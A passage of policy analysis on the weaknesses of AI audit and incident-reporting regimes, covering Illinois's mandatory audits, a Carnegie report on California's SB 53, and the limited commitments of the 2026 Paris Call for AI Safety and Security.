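Mandatory audits like those in Illinois should help, because they don't depend on a developer choosing to be audited. They could still be weak if the developer picks a friendly auditor or the auditor checks only paperwork. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California needs to be better able to support outside evaluation and to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. There are few independent experts. Since working on that report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its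 advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

An international agreement could in principle give evaluators similar access everywhere. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can therefore sign without agreeing to withhold any particular model, and it would be hard to prove that it had broken its commitments.

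The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that delayed a model for outside testing would still be competing with companies that hadn't made even this promise.
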